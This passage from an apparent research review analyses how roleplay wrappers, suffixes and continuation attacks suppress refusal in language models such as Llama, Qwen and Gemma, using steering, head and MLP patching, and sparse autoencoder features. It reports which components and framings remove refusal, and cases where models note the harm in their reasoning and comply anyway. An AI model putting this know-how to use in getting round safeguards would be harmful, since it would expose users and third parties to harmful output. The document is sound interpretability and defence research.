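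Causal masking also partly explains the stable score at the request, since the suffix cannot change the states at request tokens that come before it. The persona and scenario can change those states, so the high scores are still informative about those two parts of the prompt.

Another problem with comparing the plain and wrapped prompts is that only the original plain prompts included a baseline system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's turn. The message can influence every activation after it, so its absence from the wrapped prompts could account for some of the fall from 1 to 0.14. Subtracting the benign average cancels any effect the message has equally on harmful and benign requests, but not an effect specific to harmful ones.

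This confound cannot easily explain the gap between lost and kept refusals, because the wrapped prompts in both groups lacked the system message. It also doesn't affect the eight-version experiment, in which the team kept the system message fixed. Harmful compliance still rose from 13.9% to 80.2% in that experiment, so the wrapper's text affects compliance.

Reasoning models provide some independent evidence that recognising harm doesn't prevent compliance. In Qin and colleagues' villain scenes, Qwen3-32B mentioned the risk in its written reasoning in 66% of cases, and 86% of attacks succeeded. If both figures cover the same cases, the model noted the risk and complied anyway in at least 52% of them. Written reasoning is not a direct record of a model's computation, but Chowdhury and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B still complied with 91% of wrapped harmful AdvBench requests when its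 reasoning was turned on.

### Restoring refusal where the reply begins

To test whether the assistant-start activations affect the reply, the team added back the missing part of the contrast. This edit, called *repair*, changes every assistant-start token at one layer of a wrapped harmful run:

new activation = old activation + α(r − d)

With the best layer and strength α, repair made Llama refuse 100% of the requests that the wrapper had got it to answer, for all four wrappers and both benchmarks. The best results ranged from 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5 and from 76% to 100% in Gemma. Repair worked best at layers 10 and 11 in Llama, 13 to 17 in Qwen2.5, and mostly 17 to 19 in Gemma. In Qwen3, repair raised refusal by 100 points for the historical wrapper on AdvBench but by only 0.2 for the military one.

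These results are exploratory because the team calculated r and d from the same requests it used to test the edit, tried the edit at every layer with several strengths, and reported the best outcome. Some of the success may come from that selection, so the sweep is better for choosing where to look than for estimating the size of the effect.

The best edit strengths also added back more than the wrapper had removed. Suppose the score is 0.14 at the edited layer. With α = 1, the edit restores the contrast along r to 1, its value for a plain request. With α = 1.5, a typical best strength for Llama, the contrast becomes 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.43, or 43% more than for a plain request. The result shows that a push along this direction can cause refusal, but not that restoring only what the wrapper removed would have been enough.

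The opposite test has a similar problem. The team took plain harmful requests and subtracted α times the activation's component along r, with α = 2, which stopped between 89% and 96% of Llama's refusals. Setting α to 1 would have removed the component, but setting it to 2 reverses it, so +5 becomes −5. The results therefore don't show that refusal depends on the component's presence. In Qwen3, the same kind of edit reduced refusal by at most 6.4 points in the available AdvBench tests.

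#### A test on separate requests

An earlier version of the paper reports a better-controlled experiment on Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how the harmful–benign contrast changed between the complete wrapper and a version with the same persona, task and rules but with the request at the end. They used one set of requests to calculate the direction of this change and choose the layer and strength, then subtracted the direction from the assistant-start activations on another set.

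Refusal rose from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random directions of the same length changed it by about one point on average. Applying the same edit to the last five tokens of the request raised refusal by only 1.8 points. This confirms that the edit's effect depends on position, but it is weak evidence that the request's states don't matter. The team had calculated the direction at the assistant-start tokens and might have needed a different one at the request.

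The team then split the edit into a part along r and a part perpendicular to it. With one fixed layer and strength for each model, the full edit raised refusal by 42.5 points, the part along r by 38.3, and the perpendicular part by 4.5. So at this site, most of the edit's effect comes from the same contrast that separates plain harmful requests from benign ones.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about persona prompts in Falcon-Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Strengthening the refusal direction more than halved the success of roleplay attacks but did not stop them. Success fell to 17.5% only when the edit also removed a separate persona direction, calculated from how the roleplay wrapper changes harmful prompts. In Mistral-7B, the same combination reduced success only from 86%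 to 51%.

The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the persona and refusal directions are partly opposed. Their cosine similarity is −0.30, so removing 10 units of the persona direction also raises the component along the refusal direction by 3. Some of the benefit of removing the persona may therefore come from strengthening refusal. The wrappers and models also differ, and it remains unclear from the two sets of results whether roleplay usually needs a second correction.

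### The effect on benign requests

An edit that makes a model refuse everything would also stop jailbreaks, so Chowdhury and colleagues tested their steering on both harmful and benign requests. They steered the assistant-start activations towards the average for prompts without a scenario. The test used 258 reserved AdvBench pairs, two wrappers and two layers per model, and none of its prompts had a persona.

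| Model | Change in harmful compliance (points) | Change in refusal of benign requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse nearly all benign requests, so it caused general refusal rather than restoring the model's ability to refuse requests because they are harmful. Llama's results differed by layer, which the averages don't show. At layer 13, the edit cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points, depending on the wrapper, but raised benign refusal by 66 to 67 points. At layer 12, it cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised benign refusal by about one point. A more selective edit may therefore be possible, although the layer-12 edit left most of the harmful compliance in place.

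A model can also keep a role and still refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which the first turn gave Qwen3-32B the role of a criminal adviser. The role moved the model's activations away from those of its default assistant persona. Limiting that movement removed the harmful answers. The model still accepted the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

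#### A later layer for persona steering

The layers that matter for roleplay in Llama also seem to differ between studies. Zhong and Li's *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona. Refusal fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the replies became incoherent or otherwise unusable. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, while removing it at layer 18 had almost no effect. They conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal late in the model, after earlier layers have computed it.

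Zhong and Li's experiment shows that a persona direction can stop refusal from layer 20 onwards, but it locates this effect less precisely than it appears to. They added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there immediately cancels their own edit, and removing it at layer 18 is too early to cancel it. Removing it at layers 22 and 24 restored progressively less refusal, as expected if the layers in between had already responded to it. The result is compatible with the effects that Chowdhury and colleagues found at layers 10 to 15, because a roleplay prompt can change activations from the first layer.

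### Replacing heads and MLPs

To find the components responsible, Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench requests placed in the security-exercise wrapper. At the assistant-start tokens, they replaced the outputs of attention modules, MLPs and single attention heads with those from a prompt that lacked either the scenario or the suffix. None of the prompts included a persona.

They selected components on small discovery sets, including 32 pairs for the head tests, then tested the same components on 128 checking pairs and 258 reserved test pairs. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance for the main components. The reverse swap copies a component's output from the prompt with the scenario or suffix into the prompt without it.

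| Component | Part missing from the source prompt | Discovery pairs | Test pairs | Reverse swap, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −81.2 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| MLP in layer 10 | Suffix | −65.6 | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Three heads in layer 12 | Suffix | −59.4 | −29.5 | +1.2 |

The effects shrank by 31% to 50% from the discovery pairs to the test pairs. Some shrinkage is normal, because choosing the components with the largest effects on 32 pairs favours those whose effects were large partly by chance. The checking and test results differed by only about two points, which is good evidence that the remaining effects are stable.

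However, most of the 258 test pairs must have already appeared in the repair tests on Llama, which used up to 453 of AdvBench's 520 requests. The team chose the components before running this test, but its earlier work with the same requests could have influenced the design.

As a control, the team swapped random groups of three heads. On the test pairs, this left harmful compliance about the same or raised it by up to 16.3 points, so the reductions don't come from disturbing just any three heads. One of the original random groups did cut compliance by 37.2 points, but it included one of the three selected heads in layer 15, and the team left it out of the main comparison. That head may account for much of the group's effect, since swapping it alone lowered compliance by 46.9 points on the discovery pairs.

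Replacing the entire attention output of layer 15 lowered compliance by 37.2 points on the test pairs, less than replacing just three of its heads did. The layer's other heads probably counteract these three. Testing only whole modules would have underestimated the three heads' effect on compliance.

The reverse swaps had much smaller effects, possibly because of redundancy or the yes-or-no labels. Either way, the components do not switch harmful compliance on and off regardless of the rest of the prompt.

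Unlike the steering edits, the head and MLP swaps changed refusal of benign requests by less than one point. This doesn't establish that the swaps preserve normal behaviour, because Llama already handled benign requests poorly when the scenario and suffix were present. Before the swaps, it gave useful help on only 14.3% of them, and the judge labelled 31.4% of the replies as harmful.

### What the heads respond to

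The layer-15 heads might detect whether the prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote three pairs of instructions, each with an action version and an analysis version, and kept the rest of the wrapper the same. Llama refused all 32 test requests under every action version but complied harmfully with 53% to 81% of them under the analysis versions.

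Copying the three heads' outputs from action prompts into analysis prompts cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points, compared with at most 3 for random heads. This is expected if the heads represent the difference between action and analysis. But they seem to represent something else too, because swapping their outputs between two analysis prompts also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another.

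The heads therefore respond to something that varies with the exact wording of the instructions. They may carry information about action and analysis along with other things, or they may respond to particular words that tend to distinguish the two. Every version also ended with the same suffix, which contained language about simulation, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of fiction.

### Testing a route between components

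The layer-10 MLP and the three heads in layer 12 both affect how the model responds to the suffix. Since the MLP comes first, it might act by changing what the heads do. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with a downstream restoration experiment. They replaced the MLP's output as before, but forced the later heads to keep the outputs they had in the unedited run. If the MLP acts through those heads, holding them fixed should remove some or all of the replacement's effect.

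| Intervention on 32 checking pairs | Change in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|
| Replace the MLP's output | −40.6 |
| Replace the three heads' outputs | −34.4 |
| Replace both | −53.1 |
| Replace the MLP's output and hold the three heads fixed | −40.6 |
| Replace the MLP's output and hold random heads fixed | −34.4 |

Holding the selected heads fixed left the MLP's effect unchanged, while holding random heads fixed weakened it slightly, by the equivalent of two requests. This result doesn't support the proposed route from the MLP to the selected heads.

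Replacing both had less effect than the sum of the two separate effects, which was −75 points. This could be because the components share a route, or equally because both swaps restore refusal on some of the same requests, each of which counts only once in the combined effect.

The team also looked for later components that receive the effect. They used 32 discovery pairs, on which swapping the layer-15 heads cut compliance by 40.6 points, and held one later module fixed at a time after the swap. Holding the layer-15 MLP fixed reduced the effect to 28.1 points, but so did holding the layer-16 MLP fixed, which the team had chosen as a control. The result therefore isn't evidence of a route specifically through the layer-15 MLP. In the same test for the layer-10 MLP, holding a candidate in layer 11 fixed gave the same result as holding a control in layer 13 fixed.

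With 32 pairs, each request accounts for 3.1 percentage points, so these tests could easily miss a modest dependence. The effect could also pass through many components, in which case holding any one fixed would make little difference. A failed restoration test is therefore evidence against a strong dependence on the component tested, but it doesn't show that the two components are independent.

Changing three heads in layer 15, or one MLP in layer 10, affects whether Llama complies with many requests in one kind of wrapper. The experiments do not establish a pathway from the wrapper through the MLP and heads to the reply, or connect these components to the weakened contrast at the assistant-start tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues leave open whether the swaps restore refusal by restoring that contrast. They could test this by measuring the projection score after each swap and then blocking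 its recovery.

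## Attention heads and MLPs that carry or suppress refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues found a few attention heads and one MLP that affect compliance under one kind of roleplay wrapper. Other researchers have looked for such components under continuation attacks, optimised suffixes and jailbreaks collected from the internet. They report components in different layers, partly because their tests measure different things.

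### Ways to test a component

Patching a head's output tests what differs between two runs, and the measured effect includes the responses of all later components.

Zeroing an attention head removes its whole output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they zeroed heads in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences, which removes the information that varies between the sentences and keeps what they share.

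Scaling multiplies a head's output by a number w. Setting w to 0 zeroes the output, and setting it above 1 amplifies it. Amplifying a head shows how its output can affect the reply. But the head may never reach that strength in normal use, so a large effect doesn't show that the head had much effect in the original run.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only as it reaches one chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final logits. Heads between the two keep their original outputs, and everything after the receiver computes as usual.

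Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a component that acts directly from one that acts through another, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose head A adds 1 point to the refusal score directly, and a later head, C, adds 2 more in response to A's output. Ordinary patching that cancels A's output lowers the score by 3. Path patching from A to the logits lowers it by 1, and from A to C by 2.

In the version Wang and colleagues used, MLPs still respond to the change, so a "direct" route from a head to the logits can pass through several MLPs. This matters for refusal because late MLPs may supply much of the refusal signal.

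The choice of test can change which heads seem important. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for heads that turn the detection of sensitive content into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output. But when Frank swapped the outputs of ten candidate heads between sensitive and matched control prompts, that head had the strongest combined effect across the two swap directions, though it accounted for only about 1.1% of the gap in one direction and 0.3% in the other.

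Removing that head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. A similar head in Phi-4-mini also affected later heads, but the model still refused all 30 test prompts without it. Refusals fell to 18 of 30 only when Frank intervened on 26 heads. A head can therefore influence later components even if removing it changes none of the replies.

### Competing heads in a continuation attack

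Deng and colleagues tested individual heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using refused and jailbroken prompts that differ only in where one short instruction appears. They tested every head in Llama-2 and found that most had little effect. The influential ones were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The team also mapped the heads in Qwen but did not name the main layers.

They then zeroed each of the ten highest-scoring heads during the jailbreak, calling a head a safety head if attack success rose and a continuation head if it fell.

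#### The score used to find the heads

The team calls the sweep path patching and scores each head by KL divergence. Let R, J and P be the next-token distributions of the refused, jailbroken and patched runs:

score = KL(R‖J) − KL(R‖P)

According to the paper, the patched run is the refused run with one head's activation copied from the jailbroken run, and a large positive score means the patch has restored the output towards refusal. These statements are incompatible because the run was already a refusal before the patch, so there was no refusal to restore.

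Suppose KL(R‖J) is 5. If a head has no effect, the patched run matches the refused run exactly, so KL(R‖P) is 0 and the score is 5, the highest possible. If a head reproduces the jailbreak's whole effect by itself, the score is 0. The interpretation makes sense only if the patch instead goes from the refused run into the jailbroken run.

| Effect of the patch | Score as defined | Score with the patch reversed |
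|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 0 |
| Output becomes that of the other run | 0 | 5 |

The reported results look more like what patching in the reverse direction would produce, since most heads show small changes and a few show large ones. Under the printed definition, most heads would score close to the maximum. The team probably either patched that way or calculated a different score, and described it wrongly.

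The mistake still affects how to interpret the map of layers. A reversed patch finds heads whose refused-run output helps restore refusal, while the patch as described finds heads whose jailbroken output disrupts it. The two sets of heads can differ if the model has redundant routes to refusal. Layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 are therefore better treated as candidate locations than as established ones.

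In both versions, the jailbroken prompt ends partway through a reply, while the refused prompt ends where the reply is about to start. The model would predict different next tokens in the two runs even for a harmless request, so some of the KL divergence is unrelated to refusal.

#### What zeroing and scaling add

The later tests alter the chosen heads during the jailbreak and measure how often the model gives a harmful reply, without using this score. Their results therefore hold even if the map is wrong. But the tests cover only heads chosen from the map, so they can't show whether the sweep missed more important ones.

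The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in Llama-2 after the team changed three heads of each kind. Amplified outputs are five times their normal size.

| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Amplify safety heads | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Amplify continuation heads | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Zero safety heads | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
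| Zero continuation heads | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Zero random heads | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

The team labeled the heads by the effect of zeroing them, so the zeroing results partly follow from the labels. Amplifying the heads is a new test, and both kinds had the predicted effect on all three datasets.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises primarily from competition between the two kinds of head. Amplifying the heads supports the idea that they compete, but zeroing them better shows how much the unmodified jailbreak relies on them. With the three continuation heads zeroed, attack success on AdvBench was still 11.2%, or 70% of its original rate. Other heads or MLPs must therefore be able to sustain most of the attack, at least when these three are missing.

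A further experiment tested amplification against a random-head control. The team amplified each kind of head in a separate run and used the difference between the two sets of logits to steer the reply. On JailbreakBench, this cut attack success in Qwen from 36% to 9%, compared with 30% using random heads. In Llama-2, attack success fell from 26% to 11%, compared with 24% using random heads.

The replies in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, so the automated judge scored only their openings. A model that starts to comply and then refuses could count as jailbroken.

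#### Recognising harm or producing a refusal

The safety heads could help the model recognise harm or refuse after recognising it. Deng and colleagues investigated this with a version of the reply inversion task, in which the model answers "Yes" if a request is harmful and "No" if it isn't. The table gives the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that each model identified as harmful.

| Model | Safety heads zeroed | Unchanged | Amplified five times |
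|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.5 | 89.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1 | 97.1 | 44.6 |

In Llama-2, zeroing the heads reduced recognition of harmful requests, and amplifying them increased it. Amplification raised the rate of "Yes" answers for harmless requests only from 0.2% to 2.0%, so the heads did not simply make "Yes" more likely for every request. The drop after zeroing is weaker evidence, because a damaged model that gave no usable answer would also fail to identify harm.

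In Qwen, removing the heads changed nothing, so the model does not need them to recognise harm. Amplifying them made the answers worse, as expected if the heads push the model towards "No" or towards refusing to answer. Deng and colleagues therefore conclude that the safety heads mainly support recognition in Llama-2 and refusal in Qwen. They ran this test on plain requests, though, so it shows what the heads can do but not which function the jailbreak disrupts.

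### Heads that stay active under attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared how attention heads behave on plain requests and successful jailbreaks. The attacks included optimised suffixes, automated rewrites and prompts filled with many example exchanges. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

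#### Projecting the refusal direction back

The team calculated a refusal direction r at a middle layer, 12 in Llama-3 and 14 in Llama-2. They then worked out how much each earlier head contributes to it. A head's output matrix W converts its internal output o into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. The contribution along r is:

(W o) · r = o · (Wᵀ r)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The equation lets a researcher convert r into the head's own coordinates once, then compare every output with the result. Suppose W turns (a, b) into (a, 2a + b), and r is (0, 1). Then Wᵀ r is (2, 1). For o = (3, −1), the head adds (3, 5) to the residual stream, and the component of (3, 5) along r is 5. The dot product of o and Wᵀ r is also 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

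To reach earlier layers, the team also projected the direction back through the matrices that determine what each head reads, summing the results over all heads in a layer. As printed, this procedure counts only routes that pass through a head in every intervening layer. It leaves out MLPs and the simplest route, in which an early head's output stays in the residual stream until the middle layer. The scores in the earliest layers, up to a dozen steps back, are therefore the least reliable.

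#### Suppressed and strengthened heads

The team scored each head at the end of the prompt to find those that distinguished plain harmful requests from benign ones. In Llama-3, 80 of these heads behaved much the same under attack, 21 contributed less to the refusal direction, and 17 contributed more. In Llama-2, the counts were 43, 20 and 19. Most of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, and most of the strengthened ones were in layers 5 to 12.

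Pushing the suppressed heads' outputs away from the refusal direction on plain harmful requests raised the rate of harmful replies from about 0% to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Disturbing the suppressed heads is therefore enough to stop refusal.

Yin, Han and Li's test does not establish that jailbreaks work the same way, because it used no jailbreak and the team chose the strength of the intervention. They say that real attacks may use other routes. Restoring these heads' normal outputs during a real attack would be a more direct test.

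The evidence about the signal that survives the attack is also mixed. The attack reduced average activity in heads from layer 14 onwards by 44% in Llama-2, from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222, and by 28% in Llama-3. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered the remaining activity by another 18% and 14%, respectively, so most of it must come from other components.

It is also unclear whether the strengthened heads preserve information about the harmful request. Yin, Han and Li divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens and found that the request contributed about equally to the suppressed and strengthened heads. The scores differed because the text added by the attack lowered those of the suppressed heads and raised those of the strengthened ones. They infer that attacks leave representations of harm in place, but the strengthened heads might instead respond to the attack's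 wording. Adding the same text to benign requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Bypassing layers and attention modules

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* reports differences in activations and also tests an intervention on much larger components. At every layer, a classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. Wherever this estimate exceeds 70%, the intervention bypasses either the whole layer or only its attention module.

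The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts. Of the jailbreaks, 22 still produced harmful answers when whole layers were bypassed, compared with 39 when only attention was bypassed. The paper infers that complete layer outputs capture more of the computation behind jailbreaks than attention does. This inference is plausible, but bypassing a whole layer also removes its MLP and disrupts the model more.

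Disruption matters because the paper counts incoherent, repetitive or cut-off replies to jailbreaks as successful defences. It also counts jailbreaks that would have failed without the bypass. The intervention disrupted replies to only 6 benign prompts when it bypassed whole layers and 8 when it bypassed attention. This is limited reassurance, because the classifier is designed to leave benign prompts alone. A better control would be to bypass the same number of randomly chosen layers on the jailbreak prompts.

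The experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with refusal already removed. This prevents existing safeguards from inflating the defence's measured effect, but it also means the experiment cannot show that bypassing layers restores a suppressed refusal.

Most of the 22 remaining failures were persona or roleplay prompts that repeat their instructions throughout the text. According to the paper, some of their influence may persist through the layers left in place. Attacks that affect many layers weakly can also stay below the classifier's threshold. A few failures were milder replies that kept the attack's framing but didn't immediately give explicitly harmful content.

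### The part played by MLPs

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Yin, Han and Li analyze MLPs. Weng, He and colleagues argue in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) that attention supplies information about harm, which later MLPs turn into refusal. They compared 18 pairs of models, each made up of one model before and after post-training. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the attention outputs before post-training, and did not systematically improve afterwards. The MLPs' contribution to refusal words on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, rose in all 18 pairs.

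The last quarter of layers also accounted for a larger share of the MLPs' positive contributions, with the median rising from 23% to 64%. Some of this concentration may come from the measurement, which applies the model's final output step at every layer. It could miss earlier MLPs that contribute to refusal in a form that this step cannot yet convert into refusal words.

Weng and colleagues found stronger evidence by copying attention outputs between 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, at the position just before the reply. They then repeated the swap while holding a set of later MLPs at their original outputs. In Gemma4-12B without reasoning, the model refused 14 of the harmless requests at first, 58 after the attention swap, and 16 when the later MLPs were also held fixed. In Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14.

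To check that the effect was specific to MLPs, the team used 50 new pairs and held either the MLPs or the attention modules fixed in the same layers. The table shows how much of the swap's effect on the final refusal score holding each one fixed removed. A negative number means the effect grew.

| Model | MLPs held fixed | Attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
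| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

This evidence supports a route from attention through later MLPs, but it doesn't single out particular MLPs, because holding random sets of later MLPs fixed also removed much of the effect. In Gemma4, a random set removed as much as 84% of the effect, compared with 87% for the selected set. The route seems weaker in some models, since holding the selected MLPs fixed removed only 11% to 19% of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning.

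Chowdhury and colleagues found no clear route when they held one later module fixed at a time. Weng and colleagues held several fixed together, which is more likely to reveal an effect that is spread across layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which moved the weights of four MLP layers at a time between related 7-billion-parameter models, also found that the influence of MLPs is spread out. On 30 harmful AdvBench requests, moving layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals (10), but moving layers 16 to 19 produced 9.

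*Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 50 MLP neurons that control formulaic refusals. Ablating them disrupted the standard refusal phrasing, but the model could still warn about harm or argue against a harmful premise. An experiment that scores only refusal words would therefore overstate how much safety depends on those neurons.

### Whether the studies find the same layers

The layers differ even between two studies of the same model, Llama-2-7B. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from where the researchers looked.

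| Study | Model | Layers examined | Main layers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | All | Heads in 15–17 and 25–27 |
| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-2-7B | 0–14 | Suppressed heads mostly in 0–3, strengthened heads in 5–12 |
| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-3-8B | 0–12 | Suppressed heads mostly in 0–3, strengthened heads in 5–12 |
| *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal removed | All | Depends on the prompt |
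| Weng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All | Attention in 10–17, MLPs in 22–23 |

Yin, Han and Li stopped at layer 14 in Llama-2, before the first group of layers that Deng and colleagues highlight, so the two studies could not have found the same groups of heads. Their results are compatible if an attack first weakens early heads and later heads then respond to the change. However, neither team tested a connection between the groups, and they studied different attacks.

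Deng and colleagues' sweep could, in principle, have found the early heads, but if their patch held every other component at its original output, as their description suggests, it measured only each head's direct effect on the logits. An early head that acts through later heads would then score low. The layers in the table from Weng and colleagues are also ones they chose for an intervention, not the result of a search for the single most important location.

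### Lost recognition or a lost link to refusal

These experiments do not settle whether jailbreaks stop the model from recognising harm or stop that recognition from leading to refusal. Yin, Han and Li favour the second explanation, but they measured the heads' contributions to a *refusal* direction, and activity along that direction does not clearly show that the model still recognises harm. The classifier in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* distinguishes jailbreaks from benign prompts but does not measure harmfulness or refusal.

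Weng and colleagues measured recognition and MLP contributions to refusal separately and found that the results varied by attack. An attack that rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks had the lowest recognition scores and weak MLP contributions. Two automated attacks written in natural language had higher recognition scores but also weak MLP contributions. These are average activations for each kind of attack, so they show which signals were weak but not which weakened signal caused the harmful answers. With optimised suffixes, the MLP contributions were close to those for plain harmful requests, probably in part because many of these attacks failed.

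Yin and colleagues restored many refusals in reasoning models by ablating a few attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, which is some of the best causal evidence for a lost link. They warn that other components may compensate for a missing head, so ablation may not reveal what the head normally contributes. They also left MLPs largely unexamined, although their results suggest that some of the information needed to refuse survived until the end of the reasoning.

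## Explaining a single jailbreak by a few feature changes

An attention head or MLP carries several kinds of information, so finding one that affects refusal doesn't show which information mattered. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for heads and neurons, and study the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Averaging over many jailbreaks is a separate problem because different prompts may work in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja therefore look for the smallest set of feature changes that would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak.

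### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x from the list:

f = φ(Wₑ x + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b, and the function φ turns weak values into zeros. Each feature has a fixed direction, v, in the decoder. The rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus a constant.

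Researchers usually label a feature by reading the text that activates it most or by asking another language model to summarise that text. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

Replacing a whole activation brings in everything the refused run stored at that token, including the topic and the wording. A researcher can instead change only the component along one feature's direction. If h_j is the activation in the jailbroken run, h_o is the matching one in the refused run and v has length 1, the patched activation is:

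h_j + [(h_o − h_j) · v] v

Suppose h_j is (2, 3), h_o is (1.5, 1.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The component along v is 3.6 in the jailbroken run and 2.1 in the refused run, so the patch adds −1.5v to h_j, giving (1.1, 1.8). The patched activation matches the refused run along v, and its component perpendicular to v is unchanged. If the model now refuses, a change along one direction at one token caused the refusal, which is a much more specific finding than a successful patch of the whole activation gives.

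### Features upstream of refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for early features that influence Gemma-2-2B's activation along the refusal direction. They measured the activation's component along that direction at the last prompt token in layer 15. They calculated how sensitive this component was to each feature in layer 5, summing over the prompt's tokens.

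They tried this on three harmless requests they had written to be close to the border of refusal. For a request about hugging someone, one of the top features responded to sexual content. For one about a lab experiment with bacteria, a top feature responded to infectious disease, and for one about getting a client to pay, a top feature responded to scams. When the team added one of these features at the prompt's tokens, the model refused and gave a matching reason, for example that it would not help scam people.

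A reader objected that models often decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. Arditi agreed that this happens, but replied that here the reasons did correspond to the features the team had added. The evidence partly supports this. Adding a feature for secrecy made the model treat the payment request as a question about hiding money, which is an oddly specific reason. But adding the general refusal direction also produced reasons suited to the request, such as consent for the hug and fraud for the payment. The steering itself is better evidence than the text of the refusals because it shows that these features can cause refusal. However, none of the prompts was a jailbreak, and the team describes its choice of layer 5 as arbitrary.

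In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues studied jailbreaks in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used attribution patching to find the features that most affected refusal, considering only those whose directions were close to the refusal direction. They compared the model's run on each harmful request with a run on the same request with the refusal direction removed, so they didn't have to align two different prompts.

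The team repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Some features turned up in every category (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) and influenced refusal the most, so the team called these refusal features and the rest harm features. Suppressing the harm features on plain requests reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features reduced it by 5% and 19%. This is evidence that harm features help activate refusal features. However, the team pushed the harm features past zero, so the reductions may be larger than what those features normally contribute.

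#### Paraphrased requests

The team then took harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look harmless and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm explicit again. They kept only the roughly 40% of pairs in which the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how much lower the feature activations were on the paraphrase than on the explicit version.

| Paraphrase | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
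|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Refused | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The team chose the refusal features for their effect on refusal and then grouped the prompts by whether the model refused, so the grouping alone would produce a similar fall in these features. The harm features are more informative. In Llama they barely changed, so the paraphrases seem to have prevented refusal after the model had detected the harm. In Gemma they fell by half, mostly at the template tokens.

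The difference between the models could also come from the autoencoders, because the team used a different family for each. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. With LlamaScope, the family that Yeo and colleagues used for Llama, the model recovered 96% to 98% of the time, meaning that the word returned to within twice its original rank. Features from the family used for Gemma were harder to replace.

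#### Suffixes

The usual optimised suffixes did not work well on either model, so Yeo and colleagues used suffixes made of readable framing words. These reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at a single word that frames the request as fiction. After that word, suppressing the harm features as well made little difference.

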